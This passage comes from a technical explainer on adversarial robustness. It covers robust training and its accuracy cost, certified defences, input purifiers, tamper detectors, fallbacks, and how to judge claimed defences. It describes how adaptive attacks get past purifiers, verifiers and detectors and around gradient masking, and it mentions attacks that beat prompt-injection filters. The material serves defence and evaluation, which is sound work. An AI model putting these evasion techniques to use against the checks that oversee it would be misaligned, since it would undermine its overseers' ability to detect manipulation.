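Making a model more robust can reduce its accuracy on unaltered inputs. Suppose a model can recognise a class from one strong feature, which is right 90% of the time and which an attacker's permitted changes cannot reverse. It can also add up 1,000 faint, independent features. Each has a standard deviation of 1 and an average of only 0.1 in the direction of the correct class, but their sum is right 99.9% of the time. If an attacker may shift every feature by 0.2, the averages become −0.1 and the sum is right only 0.1% of the time. Ordinary training will make the model rely on the faint features, while adversarial training will make it rely on the strong one, which lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs by almost ten percentage points.

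This matches Ilyas and colleagues' account of "non-robust features". It is less clear whether the loss is unavoidable on real images. Bunzel cites both theoretical arguments that the trade-off is inherent and claims that a better definition of robustness could remove it.

Bunzel measured the loss for 186 models on RobustBench, and the table gives the averages. The third column of figures compares each robust model with an ordinary model of the same design, where a published figure existed. The last column compares it with the best ordinary model of any design.

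| Test | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to same design | Gap to best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points | 12.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points | 7.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points | 29.5 points |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |

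How much accuracy a robust model appears to lose depends on the ordinary model it is compared with. RobustBench includes one ordinary CIFAR-10 model, whose 94.78% accuracy is only 1.1 points above the record holder's 93.68%. But the record holder is a far larger network and trained on 300 million extra generated images. The best ordinary model in Bunzel's data reaches 99.5%. An operator who chose the record holder over that model would accept more than twelve times as many errors on ordinary images.

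Whether that is worth it depends on how often attacks come and how much they hurt. Let $q$ be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, $c$ the harm from a successful attack relative to an ordinary error, $G$ the loss of ordinary accuracy and $R$ the gain in accuracy under attack. Adversarial training reduces total harm if

$$q\,c\,R > (1-q)\,G.$$

For the two CIFAR-10 models just compared, $G$ is 5.8 points and $R$ is 73.7 points, assuming that the ordinary model fails on every attacked image. If all errors do equal harm, attackers would have to alter more than 7% of all inputs for the robust model to do less harm overall. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, 0.08% is enough.

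The toll camera produces 40,000 bills a day, so losing one percentage point of ordinary accuracy would add 400 wrong bills, far more than the 60 that opponents of the toll caused. The malware filter might be a better candidate, since one infected computer can do far more harm than a delayed email, but only if the training covers changes a real file can undergo.

### Will more data and computing power close the gap?

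For CIFAR-10, probably not with present methods. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated images and fitted formulas for the loss. With $N$ parameters, $D$ images and generated images as good as real ones, their main formula is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E.$$

A larger network reduces the first term and more data reduces the second, but nothing reduces $E$. They estimate that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Their record model used a little over $10^{21}$, so the estimate extrapolates to almost a billion times more computation, and the exact numbers are not very reliable. The fits were still useful at realistic scales. They indicated that earlier researchers had used networks that were too large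 for their data, and a network with 79 million parameters then beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million.

The ceiling may be partly due to a flaw in the test. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the record model got wrong, and misclassified over a third of them. Assuming people would get all the other images right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%. The researchers judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer clearly showed the labelled class, and some plainly showed a different one. Without those 727 images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

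Three colleagues are a very small sample, and they also misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered images, which are only 32 pixels wide. So the attack did not cause all of their errors. Still, some changes within a budget of 8/255 clearly alter what such a small image shows, and those cases should not count for or against any model.

Results on ImageNet look more hopeful. Wang and colleagues increased the training computation 77-fold, using bigger networks and up to a billion images from the web. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 52.5% to 68.2%, and ordinary accuracy rose from 73.0% to 83.3%. They saw no sign that the gains were levelling off. To save computation, they did most of the training on shrunken images with an attack of one or two steps, then finished with a short period of full-size images and three steps. They estimate that the largest run would otherwise have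 needed about 20 times as much computation.

The two studies may not conflict, because a curve that will flatten near 90% can still look steep at 70%. The ImageNet test also uses half the budget on much larger images. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that extra computation helps adversarial training less than it helps ordinary training. They also had trouble reproducing some of the leading methods exactly, which makes forecasts from published results less certain. More computation will probably keep raising robust accuracy, but operators can't count on robust accuracy reaching ordinary accuracy.

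### Multimodal models

Models that answer questions about pictures usually contain an image encoder, which turns the picture into numbers the language model can use. A developer can therefore put an adversarially trained encoder in front of an existing language model. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compared several encoders in this way. The table shows scores on one of its benchmarks. FARE is a version of CLIP fine-tuned to resist attacks, and AdvXL is the training method of Wang and colleagues.

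| Encoder | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, harsher test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 75.5 | 28.4 | 26.3 | 0 |
| FARE | 67.1 | 40.9 | 35.7 | 19.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 67.5 | 51.0 | 39.5 | 32.4 |
| AdvXL with CLIP | 72.4 | 57.8 | 45.3 | 37.6 |

The last column is the most reliable, because doubling the budget barely hurt the ordinary encoder in the milder tests, which suggests that the attack was too weak to exploit the larger budget. In the harsher test, the best encoder kept about half of its original score, and it lost only three points on ordinary pictures. This is a real improvement and suggests that the gains from large-scale adversarial training carry over to models that answer in words. But many attacks still succeed, and those that Nie and colleagues ran on commercial models used budgets of up to 16/255.

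### A proof by adding noise

All the robust accuracies above were measured against particular attacks, and a better attack might lower them. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee instead. It makes many copies of the input, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, runs the model on them, and returns the class the model predicts most often. Developers normally train the model on noisy images first, because otherwise it would do badly on the noisy copies.

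Suppose a fraction $p$ of all possible noisy copies of $x$ get the label "stop". The proof groups all other labels into one class, so "stop" is certain to win as long as its share stays above one half. If an attacker changes the picture by $\delta$, with Euclidean length $r$, the proof must bound how far that share can fall.

The number of votes "stop" loses depends on which noisy pictures the model labels "stop". The attack moves the centre of the noise from $x$ to $x+\delta$, which makes pictures on the far side, in the direction of $\delta$, more common and pictures on the near side rarer. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, applied to two Gaussian distributions, the model that loses the most votes for a given $p$ labels pictures "stop" on the near side of a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, and "not stop" beyond it.

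Along the direction of $\delta$, the noise is an ordinary bell curve. For the near side to hold a fraction $p$ of the copies, the boundary must lie at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. After the attack, the centre is closer to the boundary by $r$, so the share of "stop" is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

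This stays above one half exactly when

$$r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.326 and the certified radius is 1.16. After a change of length 0.8, "stop" still gets at least about 77% of the votes. If the car treats the share of votes as its score and requires 0.70, the same formula guarantees a "stop" decision up to a radius of 0.90.

Nobody can test every noisy copy, so the operator estimates $p$ from a sample and uses a cautious lower bound. Even if all of 1,000 copies agree, the bound at 99.9% confidence is only 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. If all of 100,000 copies agree, the radius is 1.91. The proof applies only to the vote, not to the original model. It guarantees that the answer is stable, not that it is correct, so a picture that the vote gets wrong can still have a large certified radius.

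### Why 1.16 is both large and small

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker spreads a change of length 1.16 evenly over all of them, each value changes by

$$\frac{1.16}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.0030,$$

or about 0.8 on the 255-point scale. That is well below the 4/255 of the usual ImageNet test. Changing every value by 4/255 gives a Euclidean length of 6.1, more than five times the certified radius.

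But the certificate also covers changes that the 4/255 test forbids. An attacker may change one colour value in one pixel from 0 to 1, since that change has length 1, which is within the radius of 1.16. $L_2$ limits the total change and $L_\infty$ only the largest single one, so neither set of permitted pictures contains the other. Those two numbers alone therefore don't show whether a model certified to 1.16 is more robust than one tested at 4/255. The comparison also depends on image size, because on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the same radius covers a uniform change of 5.4/255 per value.

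More noise would enlarge the radius if the model could still classify the image. To reach a radius of 6.1 with $\sigma = 2$, the model would have to give the same label to about 99.9% of the noisy copies. But pixel values only run from 0 to 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 2 drowns out the image, and even 0.5 is half the full range. In randomized smoothing, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness therefore depends on how much noise is added.

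One way to certify a model without noise is to compute the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could take. If a unit computes $2x_1 - x_2$, and the attacker can move $x_1$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Carrying such ranges through every layer gives a range for each final score. If the correct class's lowest score is above every other class's highest, the attacker cannot change the answer. The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so networks need special training to keep them narrow. RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10 model with a proof at 8/255. The proof covers 32.24% of test images, and the model still classifies 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, so a better attack could lower that figure by at most 0.4 percentage points. However, the model gets only 44.73% of ordinary images right.

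Another way is to build a network whose logit vector never moves further than the input does. The gap between two logits then shrinks by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of the input change, so if the top logit leads the next by 1.0, the certified radius is about 0.71. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found that extra generated images improve such networks less and less unless the networks also grow. Its estimates for randomized smoothing improved more steadily with data.

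### Certificates against patches

Small-change certificates don't protect against the haulier's black panel because the change is too large. A panel covering 5% of a 224 by 224 picture contains about 7,500 values, and changing them all from 0 to 1 is a change of Euclidean length 87. A patch certificate instead covers any change inside one square of a stated size, wherever the attacker places it.

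One method classifies narrow vertical strips of the picture separately and counts their votes. Suppose the strips are 19 pixels wide and one starts at each of the picture's 224 columns, wrapping round at the edge. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips. Each of those could switch its vote from the winning class to its nearest rival, which narrows the lead by two, so no such patch can overturn a lead of more than 100 votes. A result of 170 to 40 is therefore certified, but 150 to 60 is not. The method's weakness is that such a narrow strip often shows too little to recognise anything.

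Masking keeps more of the picture. For the same 32-pixel patch, 36 overlapping masks of 64 by 64 pixels are enough for at least one to hide the patch completely, wherever it is. The system applies one mask to the picture and accepts the model's answer only if it stays the same under every second mask. If the model is right on the clean picture under every pair of masks, a wrong answer can't pass this check after an attacker adds a patch, because one of the second masks will hide the patch and bring back the right answer. The right answer passes when the first mask hides the patch. Certifying a picture takes up to 666 runs of the model, but the method works with ordinary classifiers.

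Both methods need a limit on the size and number of patches, and a haulier who learns that the limit is 2% can fit a panel that covers 5%. They also can't protect an object that takes up less of the frame than the patch does. If a distant stop sign is that small, the attacker can cover it completely, and no method that looks at a single frame can recover it.

### What lies outside both methods

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in the training attack. The largest model of Wang and colleagues, trained only against $L_\infty$ changes, had 71.0% robust accuracy against those changes but 46.7% against $L_1$ changes, whose sum was limited to 75, enough to turn 25 pixels from black to white. The $L_1$ result was still about 13 points better than the previous best, so some protection carries over. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool tried on ten RobustBench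 models, also includes several norms because testing with only one can miss the worst failures. Neither a robust encoder nor a certificate of radius 1.16 would stop a printed sign that tells a drone where to land, because the sign changes the scene far more than any of these budgets allow.

Latency attacks are a separate problem, because a proof that the top class stays the same does not limit how many boxes a detector produces or how many tokens a language model writes. Adversarial training can help, as it did in *Can't Slow Me Down*, if the attack used in training maximises the model's work instead of its loss. Randomized smoothing increases the load. If each answer takes 1,000 runs of the model, an attacker needs only a thousandth as many requests to fill the same hardware.

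Attacks on timing and order get past both methods without altering any values. A robust model will reliably classify a replayed recording of normal traffic as normal, because the recording is an ordinary input. Moving packets across a window boundary can change the features by more than the certified radius. A certificate also assumes that the model stays fixed, so it no longer applies once the model adapts to the batch it receives.

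## Checks and fallbacks around the model

An operator who can't retrain a model, or who doesn't want to lose accuracy on ordinary inputs, can put checks around it instead. The surrounding software can clean each input, look for signs of tampering, compare the model's output with other evidence, or refuse to act on that output. These checks also damage or reject some legitimate inputs, and an attacker who knows about a check can search for inputs that get past it.

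### Cleaning the input

JPEG compression is a simple way to clean a picture. It describes each small block of the picture as a mixture of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Suppose the step is 10 and one strength is 43, which JPEG rounds to 40. If an attacker raises the strength to 44.5, JPEG still rounds it to 40 and the change disappears. But an attacker who knows the step can raise the strength to 45.1, which JPEG rounds to 50, so the compression enlarges the change.

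A diffusion purifier adds random noise to drown out the attacker's changes, then removes the noise with a network trained to turn noisy pictures into realistic ones. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on an AI agent that looks at a web-shop page and picks one of five products. The attacker altered the photo of a wrong product so that the agent would pick it. Each pixel could change by up to 64 on the 255-point scale, which is visible but leaves the product recognisable.

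| Cleaning method | Accuracy lost on ordinary pages | Accuracy, attacker unaware of the method | Accuracy, attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise only | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion purifier | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion purifier, more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

JPEG compression helped little even against the unaware attacker, who had prepared some of the alterations to survive ordinary web compression. The purifier results in the last column may be too favourable, because a purifier's randomness makes it hard for an attacker to find the best alteration. They also come from 60 pages, so the 57.5% has a margin of error of about 12 points.

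Purifying also takes time. The agent combined four purified copies of each page, and each copy took about a second on a data-centre GPU. On photographs containing text, the purifier lowered accuracy by 4.0 points when the agent took a vote over 20 copies, which would take 28 seconds to make one after another. The drop was 10.8 points when the agent averaged over four copies. Shrinking the photographs to the purifier's usual size of 256 by 256 pixels lowered accuracy by 35.7 points, because small text became unreadable.

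*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) argues that these purifiers work mainly because their randomness hides the best direction of attack, and that they do little to remove the alteration. In the web-shop experiment, about 91% of the energy of a smooth alteration typically remained in the product photo after purification, which fits this account. Attackers can counter the randomness by averaging their gradients over many random draws, and can also use smooth changes that resemble natural content. *TARO* (2026) reports that one such attack, DiffBreak, reduced two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, although a newer purifier held up better.

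Cleaning inputs can also help against latency attacks. Gu and colleagues report that resizing images cut 90% of the time an attacked detector spent filtering boxes. They also describe two purifiers that researchers had used against slowdown attacks, but never against an attacker who optimised through the purifier. A purifier adds computation to every request, so a work budget has to include it.

### Detecting altered inputs

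A detector gives each input a suspicion score and rejects those above a threshold, which the operator sets so that few benign inputs are rejected. A simple detector rejects images for which the model's highest class score is low. An attacker can get past it by making the model confidently wrong, for example by raising $\kappa$ in Carlini and Wagner's method.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten more elaborate detectors and found that they relied on properties that were not intrinsic to adversarial examples. Many of them missed attacks even when the attacker knew nothing about the detection method.

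A recent design does better, but not well enough to rely on. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, left an image classifier unchanged and trained a copy of it, called the verifier, to judge its answers. The attack used in training searched for pictures that fooled both the classifier and the verifier. In use, the system rejects a picture if the verifier gives the classifier's chosen class too low a score. The verifier rejected 5.1 to 5.6% of unaltered pictures.

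When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 out of 255, 51 to 57% of the altered pictures that made the classifier give the attacker's chosen wrong answer also got past the verifier. Four standard detectors let through 97 to 100% when attacked in the same way. The verifier was trained only on $L_\infty$ changes, and an attack with an $L_2$ budget got past it about 95% of the time on two datasets and 38% on a third.

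The verifier's advantage came from adversarial training. Without that training, 99.8% of the altered CIFAR-10 pictures got through. So the method still needs a robust model, in the form of a second network. Adding the verifier can still be worthwhile, because using it alone would mean more wrong answers on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, where it was about eight percentage points less accurate than the classifier. With both networks, the operator has to handle rejected pictures instead of those extra wrong answers.

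### Tramèr's argument

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a mathematical reason to doubt strong claims about detectors. Suppose a system accepts an honest picture $x$ and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance $\varepsilon$. Tramèr shows how to turn it into a classifier that has no need to reject anything and withstands changes of up to $\varepsilon/2$. Given a possibly altered picture $\hat{x}$, the new classifier works as follows:

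1. Run the original system. If it accepts $\hat{x}$, return its label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search all pictures within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that picture.

If the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$, the search in step 2 always has something to find, because $x$ itself is close enough and the system accepts it. The search may find some other picture $x'$ instead, but then

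$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

The original system labels correctly every picture that it accepts within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so the returned label is right.

The argument also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust to changes of $\varepsilon/2$ can detect changes of $\varepsilon$ if it rejects an input $\hat{x}$ whenever some picture within $\varepsilon/2$ of it gets a different label. The picture halfway between the original $x$ and $\hat{x}$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both, and the classifier labels it correctly because it is robust around $x$. If $\hat{x}$ gets a wrong label, the two labels differ and the classifier rejects $\hat{x}$. This detector also rejects unaltered pictures on which the classifier isn't robust, so its accuracy on unaltered pictures falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

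Tramèr used the result to check the published claims for 14 detectors. The claims for one implied 75% robust accuracy at an $L_2$ distance of 2.9 on CIFAR-10, and therefore the existence of a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, 1.45. The best known classifier had 30% at 1.45. The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a similar breakthrough, which none of their papers mentioned. Most of the detectors had never been tested against an attack designed to defeat them.

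Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier passes this check. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, subtracting the rates of clean inputs it rejects, attacks it misses and ordinary classifier errors from 100% leaves about 30%. That would imply a classifier with 30% robust accuracy at 4/255, below the roughly 79% that classifiers had already reached in 2021.

The proof assumes an attacker who always finds the worst permitted change, so it doesn't rule out a detector that catches less skilled attackers or those who get few tries. It also counts every rejected unaltered input as an error, although sending a picture to a person may do much less harm than acting on a wrong answer. Finally, it requires the distance between inputs to obey the triangle inequality. Patch size, the usual measure for patch attacks, does not, because two pictures that each differ from the original by one small patch can differ from each other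 in two places.

The search in step 2 could also take impossibly long, so nobody can use the construction as a practical classifier. Tramèr's case against strong detectors therefore assumes that unlimited computation wouldn't make robust classification much easier. He cites evidence that robust classification is limited by a lack of data rather than computation, but regards the question as open. It is also unknown whether a similar result holds for defences that rely on randomness.

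Detecting adversarial examples is nearly, but not exactly, as hard as classifying them correctly, because a detector may cover input changes twice as large as a classifier can. Among defences with proofs, one classifier had 39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 4/255, and one detector had 37% for changes of up to 8/255.

### Comparing models or sensors

A second model or sensor helps only to the extent that it fails on different inputs. Suppose an attack fools each of two sensors 30% of the time. If $A$ and $B$ are the events that it fools each one, then

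$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A).$$

If two components each fail on 30% of attacks and their failures are independent, both fail on 9% of attacks (0.3 × 0.3). If the second fails on 80% of the attacks that fool the first, both fail on 24% (0.3 × 0.8).

| Outcome | Independent failures | Linked failures |
|---|---|---|
| The attack fools both | 9% | 24% |
| The attack fools exactly one | 42% | 12% |
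| The attack fools neither | 49% | 64% |

When the sensors tend to fail together, adding the second barely improves on the original 30%, and the two disagree much less often, so the operator gets fewer warnings.

The effect also depends on how the system combines the sensors. If a car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both to hide a real obstacle, but only one to cause needless braking. If false obstacles occurred at the same rates, an attack would cause needless braking 51% of the time with independent failures and 36% with linked ones. If the car brakes only when both sensors agree, an attacker will find it harder to cause needless braking but easier to hide an obstacle.

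Ordinary inputs also cause disagreements. Two sensors that each err independently on 2% of these inputs will give conflicting answers on about 4% of them.

The same alteration can defeat defences that work in different ways. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, optimised alterations through one public purifier and tried them on other purifiers based on filtering, compression and diffusion. Alterations limited to 4/255 succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. The attacker had access to the classifier behind the purifiers, so the result applies where only the purifier is secret. Choosing a purifier at random for each input would add little protection if the same alteration defeats most of them.

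Text filters have a similar record. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes one study in which adaptive attacks beat eight published defences against prompt injection more than half the time, and another in which they beat 12 defences more than 90% of the time. It recommends combining signals that work by different mechanisms, such as where a text came from and whether several models disagree about it. It claims that evading several such signals is strictly harder than evading a stronger version of one. That isn't guaranteed, because a single rewording might get past all of them, but an attacker who can reword a message may be unable to change its source.

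Sensors that measure different physical quantities probably share fewer weaknesses than two cameras do. A tester can check this by optimising one attack against both sensors and counting how often it fools both. Multiplying their separate failure rates would assume that the sensors fail independently, which is what the test is meant to check.

### Checking the answer against rules

A rule can check the model's answer against physical limits or business records. Suppose a depth camera running at 30 frames a second measures the vehicle ahead at 20 metres and, one frame later, at 12. That implies a closing speed of 240 metres per second, so a rule that allows at most 60 rejects the reading. An attacker who can change the pattern gradually gets past this rule by reducing the apparent distance by two metres per frame, reaching 12 metres in only four frames.

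The rule also has to allow for objects that really appear suddenly, such as a car pulling out of a side road. Ignoring them would be dangerous even without an attacker, but accepting them means an attacker can try to make a false reading look like a new object.

Rules are stronger when they use information that the attacker can't change, such as the toll operator's vehicle register. A haulier can get around a check against the register only with a false number plate. With such rules, false alarms on honest inputs come from mistakes in the records. If 0.5% of entries are out of date, 40,000 vehicles a day will produce about 200 false conflicts.

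### Abstaining and falling back

A system abstains when it doesn't use the model's answer, perhaps because the score is low, a detector has rejected the input or two sensors disagree. It then needs a fallback, which can be to provide a simpler service, stop, or hand the decision to a person.

| Fallback | Malware filter | Car's sign reader | What an attacker gains by triggering it |
|---|---|---|---|
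| Degrade | Deliver the message without its attachment | Use speed limits from a map and drive more slowly | The system relies on a weaker source, such as an outdated map |
| Stop | Hold the message | Pull over | Business mail doesn't arrive, or cars block the road |
| Hand to a person | Send the file to an analyst | Ask the driver to take over | Reviewers run out of time, or the driver isn't ready |

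Suppose the toll operator adds a detector that rejects 5% of unaltered vehicles, and staff check the pictures. The 2,000 extra checks a day cost €1,000 at 50 cents each. If each misread lorry loses the operator €10 and the detector catches 43% of altered lorries, the checks save more than they cost only if hauliers make at least 233 attempts a day. The operator could reduce the cost by checking only vehicles for which the camera's reading differs from the register.

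The choice of fallback also determines who benefits from abstention. If the operator charges unreadable vehicles the car toll, the haulier can get that toll by making the lorry unreadable, without having to get it classified as a car. If the operator charges them the lorry toll, the haulier gains nothing, but opponents of the toll can cause wrong bills by making cars unreadable. Having staff review the pictures avoids both problems until there are too many pictures to review. A sound fallback leaves an attacker who triggers it no better off than an honest user, and the tester has to check this separately for each attacker in the threat model.

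An attacker may also trigger a fallback, such as the alternative route in a remote identity check, because it is easier to beat. The fallback therefore needs the same tests as the main system.

If a car enters the fallback on a single alarm and returns to normal operation after 60 seconds without one, an attacker can keep it in the fallback permanently by altering one frame a minute, or one in 1,800 at 30 frames a second. Entering on a single alarm would also be impractical without an attacker, because a detector that rejects 5% of unaltered frames would raise 1.5 false alarms a second. Requiring ten alarms in 30 frames would prevent most false entries into the fallback, but not all, because successive frames look alike and false alarms can come in runs. An attacker could also stay just below the limit by altering nine frames out of 30.

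The National Academies chapter recommends monitors that detect falling performance while a system is in use and respond to it. It suggests testing them by making the model fail with a simulated backdoor and checking that the monitor detects the failure. To test a fallback, the tester should also fill the staff queue and time the recovery, as in a latency test.

### Where to spend the effort

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should protect the system around the model before trying to make the model robust. Their break-even formula is a simple case of the earlier comparison between robust and ordinary models, in which all errors cost the same and attacks cause the robust model no extra errors. If the ordinary model has accuracy $A$ and attackers alter a share $p$ of inputs, the robust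 model does at least as well overall when its accuracy is lower by at most $Ap$.

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are under attack, a robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. This test favors robust models, since real ones still fail under many attacks. Raff and colleagues concede that attacks can do far more harm than ordinary errors, which would justify a larger loss of accuracy. They also claim that robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, well above the 3 to 30 times that other researchers have reported.

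Raff and colleagues' strongest evidence is eight case studies, drawn mainly from MITRE ATLAS. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese government face recognition check and obtained $77 million through false invoices. A more robust face recognition model might have helped, but Raff and colleagues would have preferred to register people in person and give each a cryptographic key. They also point out that an attacker who can secretly edit a hospital's scans could more easily change the medical record.

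They also recommend identity checks for users, regular retraining so that attacks stop working, and random audits. An audit helps to estimate $p$. If people examine 1,000 randomly chosen inputs and find no attacks, $p$ is below about 0.3% at the 95% level, and with equal costs the formula allows a loss of at most 0.28 percentage points. This assumes that the auditors can recognise an attack and that attackers don't become more active later.

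If a check is itself a learned model, an attacker can search for inputs that fool both it and the main model, as the attacks on the verifier and the purifiers did. Tramèr argues that building a detector that reliably stops such attacks is about as hard as building a robust classifier. An operator who surrounds a weak model with weak checks may use more computation and reject more customers for little extra protection. However, Wang and colleagues found that attacks transfer between adversarially trained classifiers, so robust models can share weaknesses too.

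This objection applies much less to a cryptographic key or a vehicle register, because altering a picture doesn't change either of them. Raff and colleagues accept that some models need to be robust, mainly those of governments, banks, and companies whose models go into other companies' products. They also consider robust methods one of the few workable remedies for Cylance's malware detector, since anyone could buy a copy and study it.

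The toll operator should therefore start with the register, which makes most misread lorries harmless at little cost. A car that has to recognise a pedestrian has no such record. Its other sensors may help, but if they also rely on learned models, the car's safety still depends on how hard those models are to fool.

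## Judging whether a claimed defence works

Developers usually support a defence with a single number, such as 80% accuracy under attack. That number depends on the attack as well as the defence, and a better attack would lower it. One successful attack is enough to refute the claim that a defence works, so proving the claim would require showing that no permitted attack succeeds.

### Reading a claim

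A claim should first state what the attacker wants, knows and may change. "Robust to adversarial attacks" is too vague to test, unlike "90% accuracy when an attacker with full access changes each pixel by at most 8/255". Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a critic has to stay within those terms. An attack that makes larger changes doesn't refute the claim, though it may show that the defence is no use to a particular operator.

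The claim should also hold against an attacker who knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers can't work it out from the system's outputs. Fresh random noise for each input meets both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker who knows the model's normal output can find the vector by subtraction.

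The evaluation should also include an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence in order to beat it. Many developers instead make adversarial examples against the unprotected model and then run them through the defence, a test that Carlini and colleagues consider of very limited value. The Blacklight defence, for instance, stopped the standard searches but not those that researchers had adapted to it. AutoAttack is a good first test, but its settings are fixed, so it doesn't adapt to a new defence.

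Results should cover several perturbation budgets, up to the point where the defence fails. They should also include different kinds of attack, such as a gradient search, a search without gradients and a transfer attack. Adding a second version of PGD to the first reveals little more. If two attacks each succeed on 30% of the pictures but both succeed on only 10%, robust accuracy is 50%, not the 70% measured with either attack alone.

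For $n$ inputs and a measured accuracy $a$, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

When a defence is tested on 1,000 pictures and accuracy is 50%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so a reported gain of two points may be chance. This margin covers only sampling error, and testing with a weak attack can cause a much larger error. Defences that involve randomness also need repeated runs.

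Finally, the developers should report any lost accuracy, wrongly rejected inputs and added delay on ordinary inputs. The figures must also measure the right quantity. EVADE's cap on boxes, for instance, reduced the output of the filtering stage, but that reduction doesn't show that the stage ran faster. Readers should be suspicious of surprisingly good results. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the best established robust accuracy is 73.7%, a claim of 95% is more likely to come from testing with a weak attack than from a much better defence.

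Carlini and colleagues warn against treating their own much longer checklist as a test to pass. They expect that some useless defences would satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defences don't satisfy them all.

### Gradient masking

A defence masks gradients when it makes them useless to an attacker searching for inputs that fool the model, but those inputs still exist. The rounding in JPEG compression, for example, hides most tiny changes to an image, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow.

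Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence can cause this, and an answer to each. Rounding and similar steps destroy the gradient. If $g$ is such a cleaning step and $f$ is the loss of the classifier behind it, then $g(x)$ is close to $x$, so the attacker can run the real $g$ forwards and treat it as having no effect on the way back:

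$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z = g(x)}.$$

The approximation is crude, but over many steps it usually leads to an adversarial example. In the second case, the defence makes random changes, so a gradient from one draw is misleading. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws, just as the designer of a printed patch averages over distances and angles. In the third case, the defence passes the input through a long chain of computations, in which gradients become extremely small or extremely large. The attacker rewrites the problem so the search avoids the chain.

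A reader can often spot masking in the developers' own results. The paper lists five signs:

- An attack with one gradient step succeeds more often than an attack with many.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.
- Some inputs stay correctly classified even with an unlimited budget.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient search missed.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the attack's success rate.

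An attacker with full access to a model can do everything an outsider can, so if an outsider's attack does better, the white-box search has failed. A clear example is the MNIST model that mostly withstood PGD, a white-box attack, but not Square Attack, a black-box one.

A defence can also mask gradients without showing any of the signs. Randomised defences tend to disrupt gradient-free searches too, so gradient-based and gradient-free attacks may both fail. Even with perfect gradients, an attack can fail if it optimises the wrong quantity. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found several evaluations in which the best possible value of the attack's objective didn't always correspond to an error by the model.

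### The record of broken defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Each paper claimed, without a proof, that its defence was robust against white-box attackers. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, using only attacks allowed by each paper's threat model. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up.

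The table compares four of the broken defences before and after the new attacks.

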